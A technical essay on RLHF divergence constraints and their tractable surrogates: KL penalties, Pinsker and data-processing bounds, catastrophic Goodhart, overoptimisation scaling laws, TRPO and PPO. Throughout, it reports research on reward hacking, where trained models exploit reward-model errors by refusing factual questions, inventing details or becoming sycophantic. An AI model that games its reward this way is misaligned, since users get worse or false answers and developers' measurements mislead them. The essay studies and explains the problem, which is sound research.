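# What Tractable Surrogates for Divergence Constraints Bound and What They Miss

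## Divergence constraints and the quantities that replace them

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a scoring procedure gives each output a number (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The best-known use on language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses to the same prompt, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the training algorithm uses the reward model's scores as rewards for the language model. Developers fine-tune image generators in much the same way.

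Almost all of these methods limit how far the model may move from some earlier version of itself. The model in training is called the policy and is treated as a probability distribution over outputs given an input. Outputs may be robot movements, the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, or whole images. The distance between two versions is measured by a divergence, a number for how much two probability distributions differ. The divergence that a method's theory requires usually takes too much computation to calculate or enforce, so the method enforces an easier quantity, called a surrogate, which often guarantees less than the original constraint would have.

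### Why training against a reward needs a limit

A reward model learns from a finite set of comparisons, and its scores are reliable only for responses similar to those in the set. The score is therefore a proxy reward, and the true reward is the quality people want. Training can raise the proxy reward by exploiting the reward model's mistakes as well as by improving the responses.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an exactly calculated example using an imaginary model with five possible outputs. The proxy overrates two poor outputs that are initially rare. The calculation shifts probability towards outputs with high proxy scores, and a parameter sets the strength of this optimisation pressure. As the pressure increases, average true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then falls to 0.40, while average proxy reward keeps rising. This pattern is called over-optimisation,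 and the behaviour that produces it is called reward hacking.

Real language models show a milder form of it. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models against small reward models, and used the average score of two much larger reward models as their measure of true quality. Between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in that measure. The models had learned whatever their particular reward model scored too highly. Those trained against the Llama reward model left 67% and 98% of neutral factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%, typically explaining how to look the answer up instead. Those trained against the Qwen reward model invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of probes, though they had already done so in 83% and 95% before reinforcement learning.

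True quality levelled off in these runs and did not collapse. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the penalty that kept each policy near its starting point, but their direct evidence is thin. Quality fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak in a single exploratory run with a weaker penalty, compared with at most 0.007 in runs with stronger penalties. However, drops across the experiment were as large as 0.10.

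### Two limits with different purposes

Training methods limit the policy's distance from two different earlier models, and the two limits are easy to confuse.

One of these models is the behaviour policy, the version that generated the outputs for the current update. The algorithm reweights those outputs to estimate how a changed policy would score, so an output that the new policy would produce twice as often counts double. Suppose the behaviour policy gives some response a probability of 0.01 and the new policy gives it 0.20. A batch of 100 responses then contains about one copy of it, and the estimate depends heavily on that copy, which has a weight of 20. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou et al., 2026) describes the usual estimate as a first-order approximation. It matches the true objective in value and slope where the two policies coincide, and it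 becomes unreliable as they separate. The trust region is the set of policies close enough to the behaviour policy for the estimate to be reliable.

In current practice, some gap between the policy being trained and the one that wrote the responses is normal. Developers usually generate responses with one piece of software and compute updates with another, and Qi and colleagues show that the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token even when the model's parameters are identical. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) identifies another cause. Developers split a large batch into several successive updates, so by the later updates the policy has moved away from the version that wrote the responses.

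The other model is the reference model. It stays fixed, and it is most often the product of supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a language model learns from example responses. Closeness to it keeps the proxy reward meaningful. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 on the modified reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [policy(y | x) / reference(y | x)],

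where x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward model's score and β the strength of the penalty. They wanted to stop the policy from leaving "the range where r is valid". Their people had judged only style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without it, a model that trained for positive sentiment continued a passage about a woman's love with "flowed instantly easily easily easily".

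The step-size limit and the penalty towards the reference model cannot replace each other. The behaviour policy changes with every batch, so many small steps can take the policy far from where it began. If each update can change the probability of any event by 0.02, fifty updates can take an event from impossible to certain. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats the two as separate kinds of regularisation and notes that only one of them is active in many language-model runs. When developers take a single gradient step per batch, the policy still equals the behaviour policy at the moment of the update, so the step-size limit in an algorithm such as PPO has no effect and only the penalty remains. Practice varies. The DAPO recipe takes 16 steps per batch, and the open model Tülu 3 used four update iterations at its smaller sizes and one at its largest.

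Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) defines a trust region as a penalty on divergence from a "fixed reference policy", but sets that reference equal to the old policy, which is not fixed. A textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), assigns both roles to the penalty towards the reference model. *OR Else* (Rane, Tyagi and Manry, 2026) separates the roles. The reference model anchors the policy to its initial state, while the behaviour policy generates the batch and defines the probability ratio, which is the new probability of a sampled token divided by the old one.

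### Measuring the difference between two distributions

Most methods build their limits from one of three divergences. For two distributions P and Q over possible outputs y:

- Total variation: TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|. This equals the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any event.
- Kullback–Leibler divergence: KL(P || Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]. This is the average log-ratio over samples from P. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat.
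- Chi-squared divergence: χ²(P || Q) = Σ (P(y) − Q(y))² / Q(y).

KL depends on the order of its arguments. Reverse KL, the usual penalty in RLHF, is KL(policy || reference), an average over the policy's samples. Forward KL is KL(reference || policy), an average over the reference model's samples. Some papers swap the names, so the order of the arguments is more reliable than the name.

This example has a reference model with three possible responses to a question, and three policies that have moved away from it in different ways. The chi-squared row gives χ²(policy || reference).

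| | Reference | Rare response raised | Common responses shifted | Common response nearly removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Request for more detail | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Flattery | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| TV | | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Reverse KL | | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| Forward KL | | 0.18 | 0.10 | 1.13 |
| Chi-squared | | 3.65 | 0.15 | 0.61 |

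For the policy that raises flattery from 0.01 to 0.20, reverse KL is 0.50 log(0.50/0.60) + 0.30 log(0.30/0.39) + 0.20 log(0.20/0.01), or −0.09 − 0.08 + 0.60 = 0.43. Only the flattery term is positive. Forward KL is lower, at 0.18, because it weights flattery by the reference model's probability of 0.01.

The measures rank the policies differently. TV is 0.19 both for the policy that raises flattery and for the one that shifts probability between the two common responses, since each moves the same amount of probability. Reverse KL differs between those two policies by a factor of five, and chi-squared by a factor of 24. Yet reverse KL is almost the same, 0.43 and 0.44, for the policy that makes flattery common and the policy that has nearly stopped asking for detail. Forward KL is large for the policy that has nearly stopped asking for detail. Chi-squared is large for the one that makes flattery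 common, because it divides by Q(y) and so grows with the probability ratio itself. Yao and colleagues observe the same effect in a training method whose penalty amounts to a weighted chi-squared, where tokens that the behaviour policy rarely produces can dominate the penalty.

### Three facts about divergences

The *chain rule* connects whole responses to single tokens. A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

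KL(policy || reference), over responses = Σₜ E[ KL(policy || reference), over the token at position t ].

The expectation E is over the beginnings of responses sampled from the policy, because the policy is the first distribution in the KL. The left side is the sequence-level KL, and each term on the right is an average of token-level KLs. If responses are 200 tokens long and the divergence averages 0.05 nats per token, the sequence-level KL is 10 nats. Ziegler and colleagues held their policy at the same value in the sentiment task, with much shorter texts. At 10 nats, the policy's own responses are, as a geometric average, about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. Samples from the reference model would be useless for estimating how such a policy performs, which is one more reason a limit of this size cannot also serve as a trust region.

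Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation using KL: TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P || Q) / 2). It holds for either order of P and Q. Using reverse KL, the bound is 0.20 for the policy that shifts probability between common responses and 0.46 for the policy that raises flattery, though the true TV is 0.19 for both. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern over a full vocabulary, where the inequality is loose when the change falls on a few tokens. *Testing Unate Distributions* (2026) adds the inequality KL(P || Q) ≤ log(1 + χ²(P || Q)), so a limit on chi-squared also limits KL and therefore TV.

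The converse implications do not hold. If a policy gives even a tiny probability to a response that the reference model can never produce, reverse KL is infinite, even though TV may be tiny. KL is often itself a stand-in. For example, the statistics paper *On a divergence-based prior analysis of stick-breaking processes* (2023) uses it as a proxy for total variation because total variation is often hard to compute.

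Applying the same procedure, random or not, to samples from P and samples from Q cannot increase the divergence between their distributions. This is the *data-processing inequality*, and it holds for all three measures. Suppose an observer records only whether a response contained flattery. The policy that raised flattery keeps nearly all of its reverse KL in this record, while the policy that shifted probability between the other two responses becomes identical to the reference model, with a divergence of zero. A limit on the divergence between full records therefore also applies to any summary of them, but a small divergence between summaries does not limit the divergence between the full records.

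### Why nobody computes the exact divergence over responses

Token-level KL at one position is easy to compute. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the sum has 50,257 terms, and we can read every probability from the two models. For KL over whole responses, the number of terms is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the length. Ziegler and colleagues had their model write 24 tokens in the sentiment task, which allows 50,257²⁴, or about 7 × 10¹¹², continuations. Their summaries could be up to 75 tokens long, which allows more than 10³⁵². Without a maximum length, the sum has infinitely many terms, and in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) see no reason to expect an efficient shortcut for neural language models.

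The chain rule does not remove the difficulty, because its averages run over all possible beginnings of a response, which are nearly as numerous as the responses themselves. The mean log-ratio of responses sampled from the policy estimates the KL correctly in expectation, but it is noisy and sometimes negative, although the true KL never is. If a guarantee depends on the maximum over all beginnings, no feasible number of samples will establish that the worst one was among them.

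### The substitutions

Training methods deal with these obstacles by replacing the intended constraint in one or more of the following ways.

- *Maximum to average:* trust-region theory bounds the divergence in the worst state, and the algorithms bound its average over the states in the batch.
- *Distribution to one sample:* PPO compares the old and new probabilities of the one token that the behaviour policy sampled, and leaves the rest of the vocabulary out of the comparison.
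- *Sequence to token:* a limit on each token stands in for a limit on the whole response, where the divergences of all the tokens add up.
- *Value to gradient:* a penalty acts on a policy only through its gradient, and an accurate estimate of the penalty's value can come with the gradient of some other quantity.
- *Outcome to action:* a penalty on the difference between action distributions at each state, the form that *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) describes, replaces a limit on where those actions lead.
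- *Output to path:* diffusion models make an image by removing noise in many steps, and a penalty on each step replaces a limit on the distribution of finished images.
- *All responses to stored pairs:* direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the margin between a chosen and a rejected response, as *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, and so replaces an average over everything the policy might write with a loss on a fixed dataset.
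- *Reference to none:* some preference losses drop the reference model and contain no explicit measure of distance from it.

A surrogate can be too loose, permitting changes that the intended constraint would rule out, and also too strict, blocking changes that the constraint would allow. Qi and colleagues argue that PPO's ratio test blocks large relative changes to rare tokens, which move very little probability, but allows modest relative changes to common tokens, which move a great deal. Other surrogates measure a different quantity from the intended constraint, so tightening them may not help. For example, DPO's loss has no separate term for a response that appears in none of its stored pairs, so the policy can make that response common while the loss continues to fall.

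## What an exact KL bound guarantees and what it allows

When a policy drifts despite a KL penalty, the algorithm may have enforced something weaker than the intended KL, or the intended KL may have permitted the drift. To separate these explanations, suppose an algorithm can compute KL(policy || reference) over whole responses and keep it at or below any chosen limit. Any problem that remains is a weakness of the constraint, which a better surrogate would not fix.

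### The cost of making a rare response common

Take one kind of response, such as flattery, which the reference model produces with total probability q and the policy with probability p. By the data-processing inequality, the KL over full responses is at least the KL of a record that shows only whether each response was flattery:

KL(policy || reference) ≥ p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

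The two sides are equal when the policy multiplies the probability of every flattering response by one factor and of every other response by another. The right side is therefore the lowest KL at which the change is possible. For a response that the reference model gives once in 10,000 times:

| Probability under the policy | Lowest reverse KL (nats) | Actual change in probability | Largest change by Pinsker's inequality |
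|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.036 | 0.0099 | 0.13 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.60 | 0.0999 | 0.55 |
| 1 in 2 | 3.9 | 0.4999 | no limit |
| Certain | 9.2 | 0.9999 | no limit |

The hundredfold increase in the top row costs so little because its log-ratio of 4.6 counts for only one in a hundred of the policy's responses. That contributes 0.046, and the slight fall in all other responses takes off 0.010. A service that answers a million prompts a day would nevertheless go from 100 such responses to 10,000. (Chi-squared divergence would be 0.98 for this change and 9,999 for certainty, and some methods apply it to the states and actions that a policy visits.)

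Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) show in *The Importance of Online Data* that, under a KL limit, a response's probability under the policy, p, can be as much as exp(KL / p) times its probability under the reference model. At 0.1 nats, a response with a 1% probability under the policy may be more than 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference model. An error that was negligible on the reference model's samples can grow by the same factor on the policy's, so Song and colleagues conclude that a bounded reverse KL does not by itself guarantee good performance.

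Pinsker's inequality stops being useful at 2 nats, because its bound on total variation reaches 1 there, and no probability can change by more than 1. The two-outcome formula still gives a limit at 2 nats, where the response that began at 1 in 10,000 can reach 28% at most. At Ziegler and colleagues' 10 nats, any kind of response that the reference model gives at least once in 22,000 responses can become certain.

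### Averaging over prompts

So far there has been only one prompt, but in practice the limit applies to an average over prompts. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024), for example, defines the constraint as the KL for each prompt averaged over the prompt distribution. An average of 0.036 nats fits a policy that gives the rare response 1% of the time on every prompt. It also fits a policy that always gives the rare response on one prompt in 250 and matches the reference model on the rest. If those prompts concern a particular medicine, users who ask about it always get the rare response, but the average KL is still 0.036 nats. Prompts that never occur in training do not enter the average.

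### The best policy under the penalty

Averaged over the policy's responses to a prompt, the penalised reward of Ziegler and colleagues equals the average of r(y) minus β KL(policy || reference). We can write the exact maximum of this objective in closed form:

optimum(y) = reference(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve this equation for the reward, r(y) = β log[optimum(y)/reference(y)] + β log Z, and substitute it into the objective. The reference model cancels, which leaves

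β log Z − β KL(policy || optimum).

Only the last term depends on the policy, and it reaches its minimum of zero when the policy equals the optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short version of this proof. Mroueh notes that the solution under a hard limit on the average KL has the same form, with β chosen so that the average KL equals the limit.

At the optimum, the odds between two responses are their odds under the reference model multiplied by exp(difference in reward / β). A response with probability 1 in 10,000 under the reference model therefore reaches even odds once its reward is 9.2β higher than that of the alternatives. Because β is the same for every prompt, the policy moves furthest on the prompts where rewards differ most. These may be prompts where responses differ in quality or where the reward model makes its largest mistakes.

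Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) illustrate such a mistake with a toy model in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. Good outputs have a true reward of 0 and bad outputs −1, but an automated judge scores the bad ones γ higher than the good ones. If the reference model produces a bad output once in 10,000 times and γ is 1, the judge's mean squared error on that model's outputs is only 0.0004, and an audit of 1,000 of them has a 90% chance of containing no bad output. Yet at β = 0.109 the exact optimum produces bad outputs half the time, at a KL of 3.9 nats. Average true reward falls from about zero to −0.5, while the judge's average score rises to 0.5. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose correcting the judge with expert labels on outputs that an optimised policy might favour. This reduced reward hacking in their experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, but the same procedure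 with labels on the original model's outputs did not.

### Limits on gains and losses

A KL limit does guarantee something about average reward if extreme rewards are rare enough under the reference model. The condition is that the reward is sub-Gaussian: its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with some standard deviation σ. Mroueh shows that every policy then satisfies

|average reward under policy − average reward under reference| ≤ σ √(2 KL(policy || reference)).

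*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves the bound in a few lines for a model with normally distributed rewards. The proof uses the fact that, for any function f and any distributions P and Q, the average of f under P is at most KL(P || Q) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under Q. The proof sets f to t times the reward's deviation from its reference average, for some positive t. The sub-Gaussian condition limits the logarithm to t²σ²/2, so dividing by t shows that the gain is at most KL/t + tσ²/2. This is smallest at t = √(2 KL)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 KL). The same argument applied to the negative of the reward bounds the loss.

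The bound holds for the true reward as well as the proxy if both are sub-Gaussian. At 0.036 nats, average quality can fall by at most 0.27σ. At 10 nats it can fall by 4.5σ, and if quality is normally distributed, some policy reaches that limit. That policy's average response would be about as bad as the worst 4 in a million responses from the reference model. For rewards with somewhat heavier tails, Mroueh's bound has an extra term proportional to the KL.

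### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The guarantee disappears when the tails are heavier still. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a threshold t falls more slowly than every exponential in t. The paper proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any target M and any ε > 0 there is a policy whose average proxy reward exceeds M and whose KL is below ε.

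Their construction raises the total probability of all responses with reward above t to c/t, so these responses contribute at least c to the average reward. The KL is at most about (c/t) log(1/tail), where "tail" is the reference model's probability of producing such a response. For a heavy-tailed reward, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks to zero as t rises.

Suppose the tail is 1/t³ and c is 5. At a threshold of 1,000, the policy gives a high-scoring response in one of every 200 samples, and the KL is 0.07 nats. At a threshold of a million, the KL is 0.00014 nats, and the average score is still at least 5 higher. If the tail were exp(−t), the KL would be about 5 nats at either threshold.

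The same result holds for language models, whose reward depends only on the finished text. If the true reward is light-tailed, it barely changes when the KL is near zero. The proxy can then rise without limit while the policy is no more useful than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The result shows that such policies exist, though training may not find them, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to raise both the reward and the KL.

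Light-tailed errors are safer. If the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward of the exact optimum grows without limit as the penalty weakens. In that case, a high sum of true reward and error comes partly from the true reward, whereas with a heavy-tailed error it comes almost entirely from a single extreme error.

Whether the error is independent of the true reward matters as much as how heavy its tails are. In one counterexample, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The score has a normally distributed error with mean 0 and variance 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and no error otherwise. The score is therefore correct on average at every level of true reward. But a score of 10 is far more likely to come from a mediocre response with a large error than from an excellent response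 with none, so selecting ever higher scores brings the average true reward back to zero.

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, but Starling's scores for random sequences were ambiguous. They then searched for sequences that Starling overrated. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in reward at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, whereas the theorem describes large gains at small divergence. This is good evidence against heavy tails in these two models, although a search covers very few of the possible texts, and light-tailed scores do not prove that the errors are independent of quality. Over-optimisation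 can also occur without heavy tails, as in the model of Dandapanthula and colleagues, where the judge's error is bounded.

### Early measurements against KL

The best-known measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid the cost of human labels, they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies with either the PPO algorithm or best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

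With d = √KL(policy || initial policy), two curves fitted the change in true reward:

- Best-of-n: d (a − b d)
- Reinforcement learning: d (a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the reinforcement-learning curve at d = exp(a/b − 1), after which true reward falls. Larger proxies had smaller b, so their peaks were higher and occurred at larger d. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning curve probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods such as DPO.

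Kwa and colleagues measured light tails, which seem to conflict with this fall in true reward. They think the most likely explanation is that errors and quality are not independent, because text that exploits the reward model tends to be bad. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors.

The KL values for best-of-n came from the formula log n − (n−1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this is an upper bound, not the exact value earlier papers had assumed. If there are only two possible responses, equally likely, the true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. The overestimate is at most 2n(n−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response, so the formula is accurate for long, varied texts and poor for short answers.

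Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, and they warn against using KL to compare the two. Best-of-n can return a rare response only if at least one of the n samples contains it, so at n = 1,000, a response that the original model gives 1 time in 10,000 is returned at most 9.5% of the time. An arbitrary policy with the same KL, about 5.9 nats, could give that response 71% of the time.

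Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. A stronger penalty gave a higher proxy reward at any given KL, but did not measurably change the true reward at that KL. The penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping training early, and they set it to zero in all their other experiments. Lambert states that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL. The measurements are direct evidence against this, but they come from one experimental setting, and Gao and colleagues suspected that the result was sensitive to other training settings.

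### The case for the penalty

According to Lambert, a KL penalty towards a reference model is still the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF as of 2026. The main theoretical defence of the penalty is that it does more than limit damage from a faulty reward model. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue that without it, the policy with the highest average reward gives only the highest-scoring response, or a few if they tie. This would be undesirable even if the reward were perfect, because users want varied text and a model's probabilities are a useful measure of its uncertainty. Researchers have observed such a loss of fluency and diversity in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

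With the penalty, the optimal policy has the form of a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. Two responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from the reference model, which explains how a policy can learn to avoid insults and otherwise write as before. Korbak and colleagues also describe a method other than reinforcement learning that minimises a forward KL to a target distribution and performs about as well. They conclude that RLHF succeeds more because it minimises a divergence than because it maximises a reward.

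This account convincingly explains why the penalty preserves fluency and variety. The penalty protects much less against reward hacking, because the evidence comes from the reward model, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a policy can exploit a reward model's errors. An overrated response amounts to false evidence, which shifts the posterior just as true evidence would. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the Bayesian interpretation but notes, citing the measurements on true reward, that in practice an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at the same KL.

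The Bayesian account also offers little help in choosing β. Aouad and colleagues partly address this by relating the KL limit to the amount of preference data. In their model, M comparisons can support a gain in true reward of at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2sM)), where s is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Combined with the KL bound, this means the limit should grow roughly as log(sM), or by about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in data. A higher limit adds little further gain and gives the policy more opportunity to exploit the proxy.

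They tested the predicted dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A curve in √(log M) explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the highest true reward reached, although a curve in log M fitted about equally well for the smallest proxies. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from the reference model and did not train a policy, so they come close to the exact optimum the theory describes.

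## TRPO and PPO: from the worst state to sampled probability ratios

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) proved that a small enough update, chosen in the right way, cannot make a policy worse. The theorem limits the change in every state the policy could reach, but TRPO, the algorithm built on it, limits the average change over states. Its successor PPO, now the standard algorithm for language models, tests one sampled action at a time.

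### The guarantee and its constant

The theorem concerns a policy that repeatedly chooses an action based on its current state, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The return η is the expected sum of rewards, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ for some discount γ below 1. The advantage of an action is the return after taking it, minus the old policy's average return from the same state.

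An algorithm cannot measure a new policy's return from the old policy's samples. It can compute an estimate, L(new), which takes the old return and adds the average advantage of the new policy's actions, but weights each state by how often the old policy visits it. The theorem bounds the error of this estimate:

η(new) ≥ L(new) − C × max KL(old || new), with C = 4γA / (1 − γ)².

The maximum is over all states, and A is the largest absolute advantage of any action. When the two policies are the same, the right side equals the current return. An update that raises the right side therefore raises the true return by at least as much.

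The proof pairs the random choices of the two policies so that in every state they pick the same action with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the largest total variation in any state. The estimate correctly accounts for the policies' first disagreement, so its error comes only from runs with two or more disagreements, which have probability proportional to α². After the first disagreement, the new policy may be in a state that the old one almost never visited, so the proof needs a limit on total variation in every state. Because TV² ≤ KL, the proof can then replace α² with the maximum KL.

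With a discount factor of 0.99, C is 4 × 0.99 / 0.01², or 39,600 times A. The estimate L can exceed the old return by at most 200αA, while the penalty, in its total-variation form, is 39,600α²A. The bound can therefore guarantee an improvement only if α is below about 0.005. If the KL in the worst state is 0.01, the penalty is 396A, but by Pinsker's inequality the estimated gain is at most about 14A. Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that this penalty would make the steps very small.

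### How TRPO makes the limit computable

TRPO first replaces the penalty with a hard limit δ on the maximum KL, which the developer chooses. This allows larger steps, but the theorem no longer guarantees an improvement at the chosen δ. The constraint still applies to every state, and there are too many to check.

TRPO next replaces the limit on the worst state's KL with a limit, δ, on the mean of KL(old || new) over the states that the old policy visits. Schulman and colleagues call this a "heuristic approximation". TRPO estimates the mean from a batch of sampled states. In the paper's robot experiments, δ was 0.01.

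Even the mean is awkward to enforce exactly while optimising a neural network, so TRPO computes the step from a simpler formula. KL is zero where the two policies coincide and cannot be negative, so its slope there is zero too, and for small changes it is approximately quadratic:

mean KL ≈ ½ dᵀFd,

where d is the change in the parameters and F, the Fisher information matrix, holds the second derivatives of the mean KL. TRPO also replaces L with a straight-line approximation of slope g. The best direction x then solves Fx = g, and the longest permitted step is x multiplied by √(2δ / xᵀFx). The Atari policies in the paper had 33,500 parameters, so F would have had more than a billion entries. A method called conjugate gradient solves the equation approximately without writing F out, and ten iterations were enough.

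The quadratic formula's estimate can differ substantially from the true KL divergence. Take a policy with two actions, one of which has a probability of 1%, and a single parameter that shifts the log-odds between them. With a limit of δ = 0.01, the formula permits a shift of 1.42, which raises the rare action's probability to 4.0%. The true KL divergence of this change is 0.017, two-thirds over the limit.

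TRPO therefore ends each update with a line search, which starts from the full step and shortens it until L improves and the sampled mean KL, computed exactly, is within δ. In the two-action example, half the step has a KL of 0.003 and would pass. Schulman and colleagues report that without the line search, the algorithm occasionally took steps that ruined the policy. The search corrects for error in the quadratic approximation, but it does not restore the limit on the worst state.

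"Trust Region Policy Optimization" compares a limit on the mean divergence across states with a limit on the maximum. It tests both on only one problem, balancing a pole on a cart with a six-parameter policy, because that was the only problem where the maximum could be enforced. The policy trained with the maximum limit learned somewhat more slowly, and the paper concludes that the two limits have a similar effect. This is weak evidence about larger problems, where a policy meets many more kinds of state and can change sharply in a few of them.

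### What a mean over states permits

Suppose an update changes the policy in only one context, which the old policy reaches with probability p, and the KL there is 1. This is a large change, which could lower the probability of the old policy's usual action from 90% to 24%. The maximum KL is 1 whatever p is, but the mean is p, so it approaches 0 as the context becomes rarer. At p = 0.01 the mean just meets TRPO's limit of 0.01, and at p = 0.001 it is a tenth of the limit. A batch of 1,000 independently drawn states has a 37% chance of containing no example of a context with p = 0.001, in which case the sampled mean is 0.

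The mean does carry a guarantee of its own. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) used Pinsker's inequality to turn the limit on mean KL into a limit of √(δ/2) on mean total variation, and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) showed that TRPO's choice of constraint is therefore "principled", with a bound on how much worse an update can make the policy. In this bound, the return can fall by at most

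[2γξ / (1 − γ)²] × √(δ/2),

where ξ is the largest average advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy's actions have in any state. At a discount of 0.99 and δ = 0.01 this is 1,400ξ. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 100, and the bound is informative only when ξ is below 0.07. The maximum over states has also not gone away. It is now inside ξ, which depends on how bad the new policy's actions are in its worst state, and TRPO does not limit ξ.

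The harm possible in the counterexample depends on whether the policy influences which states it visits. If the rare context is a user's prompt, the policy cannot make it more common, and the loss in average reward is at most p times the loss on that prompt. If the context is a place a robot can walk to, a small change to the policy in other states may lead the robot there far more often than before.

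Recent work on language models makes the same replacement. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) states the theorem with a maximum over prompts but constrains the mean over a batch "for tractability".

### PPO's clipped objective

TRPO's calculations are complicated, and they do not work with some common network designs, such as those that share parameters between the policy and the network that predicts returns. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted an algorithm that needs only ordinary gradients. For each sampled action with advantage A and probability ratio r, PPO maximises

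min[ rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ],

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it, and ε is usually 0.2.

If the advantage is positive, the objective rises with the ratio up to 1.2 and is flat beyond it. If the advantage is negative, the objective rises as the ratio falls to 0.8 and is flat below that. In the flat regions, the sample contributes no gradient. Taking the minimum preserves the full gradient when a ratio has moved the wrong way, such as a ratio of 1.5 for an action with a negative advantage, so training can still correct it.

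GRPO, a common choice for language models, uses the same clipping as PPO but computes advantages by generating several responses to a prompt and subtracting their average reward from the reward of each one. Qi and colleagues therefore class it as a variant of PPO, and the analysis of clipping applies to both.

The ratio test is related to total variation by an identity:

TV(old, new) = ½ × the average of |r − 1| over actions sampled from the old policy.

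PPO compares |r − 1| with ε for each sampled action, so it tests an estimate of TV made from a single draw. In the earlier example where flattery rises from 0.01 to 0.20, the true TV is 0.19. Sampling the direct answer gives an estimate of 0.08, a request for more detail gives 0.12, and flattery gives 9.5. The estimate is correct on average, but 99 draws in 100 put it well below the true value, and the other puts it at 9.5, which is impossible because TV cannot exceed 1.

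In one respect, PPO's test is closer to the theorem than TRPO's. It applies separately at every sampled state, so small changes elsewhere cannot offset a large change at a rare state, provided the batch includes that state.

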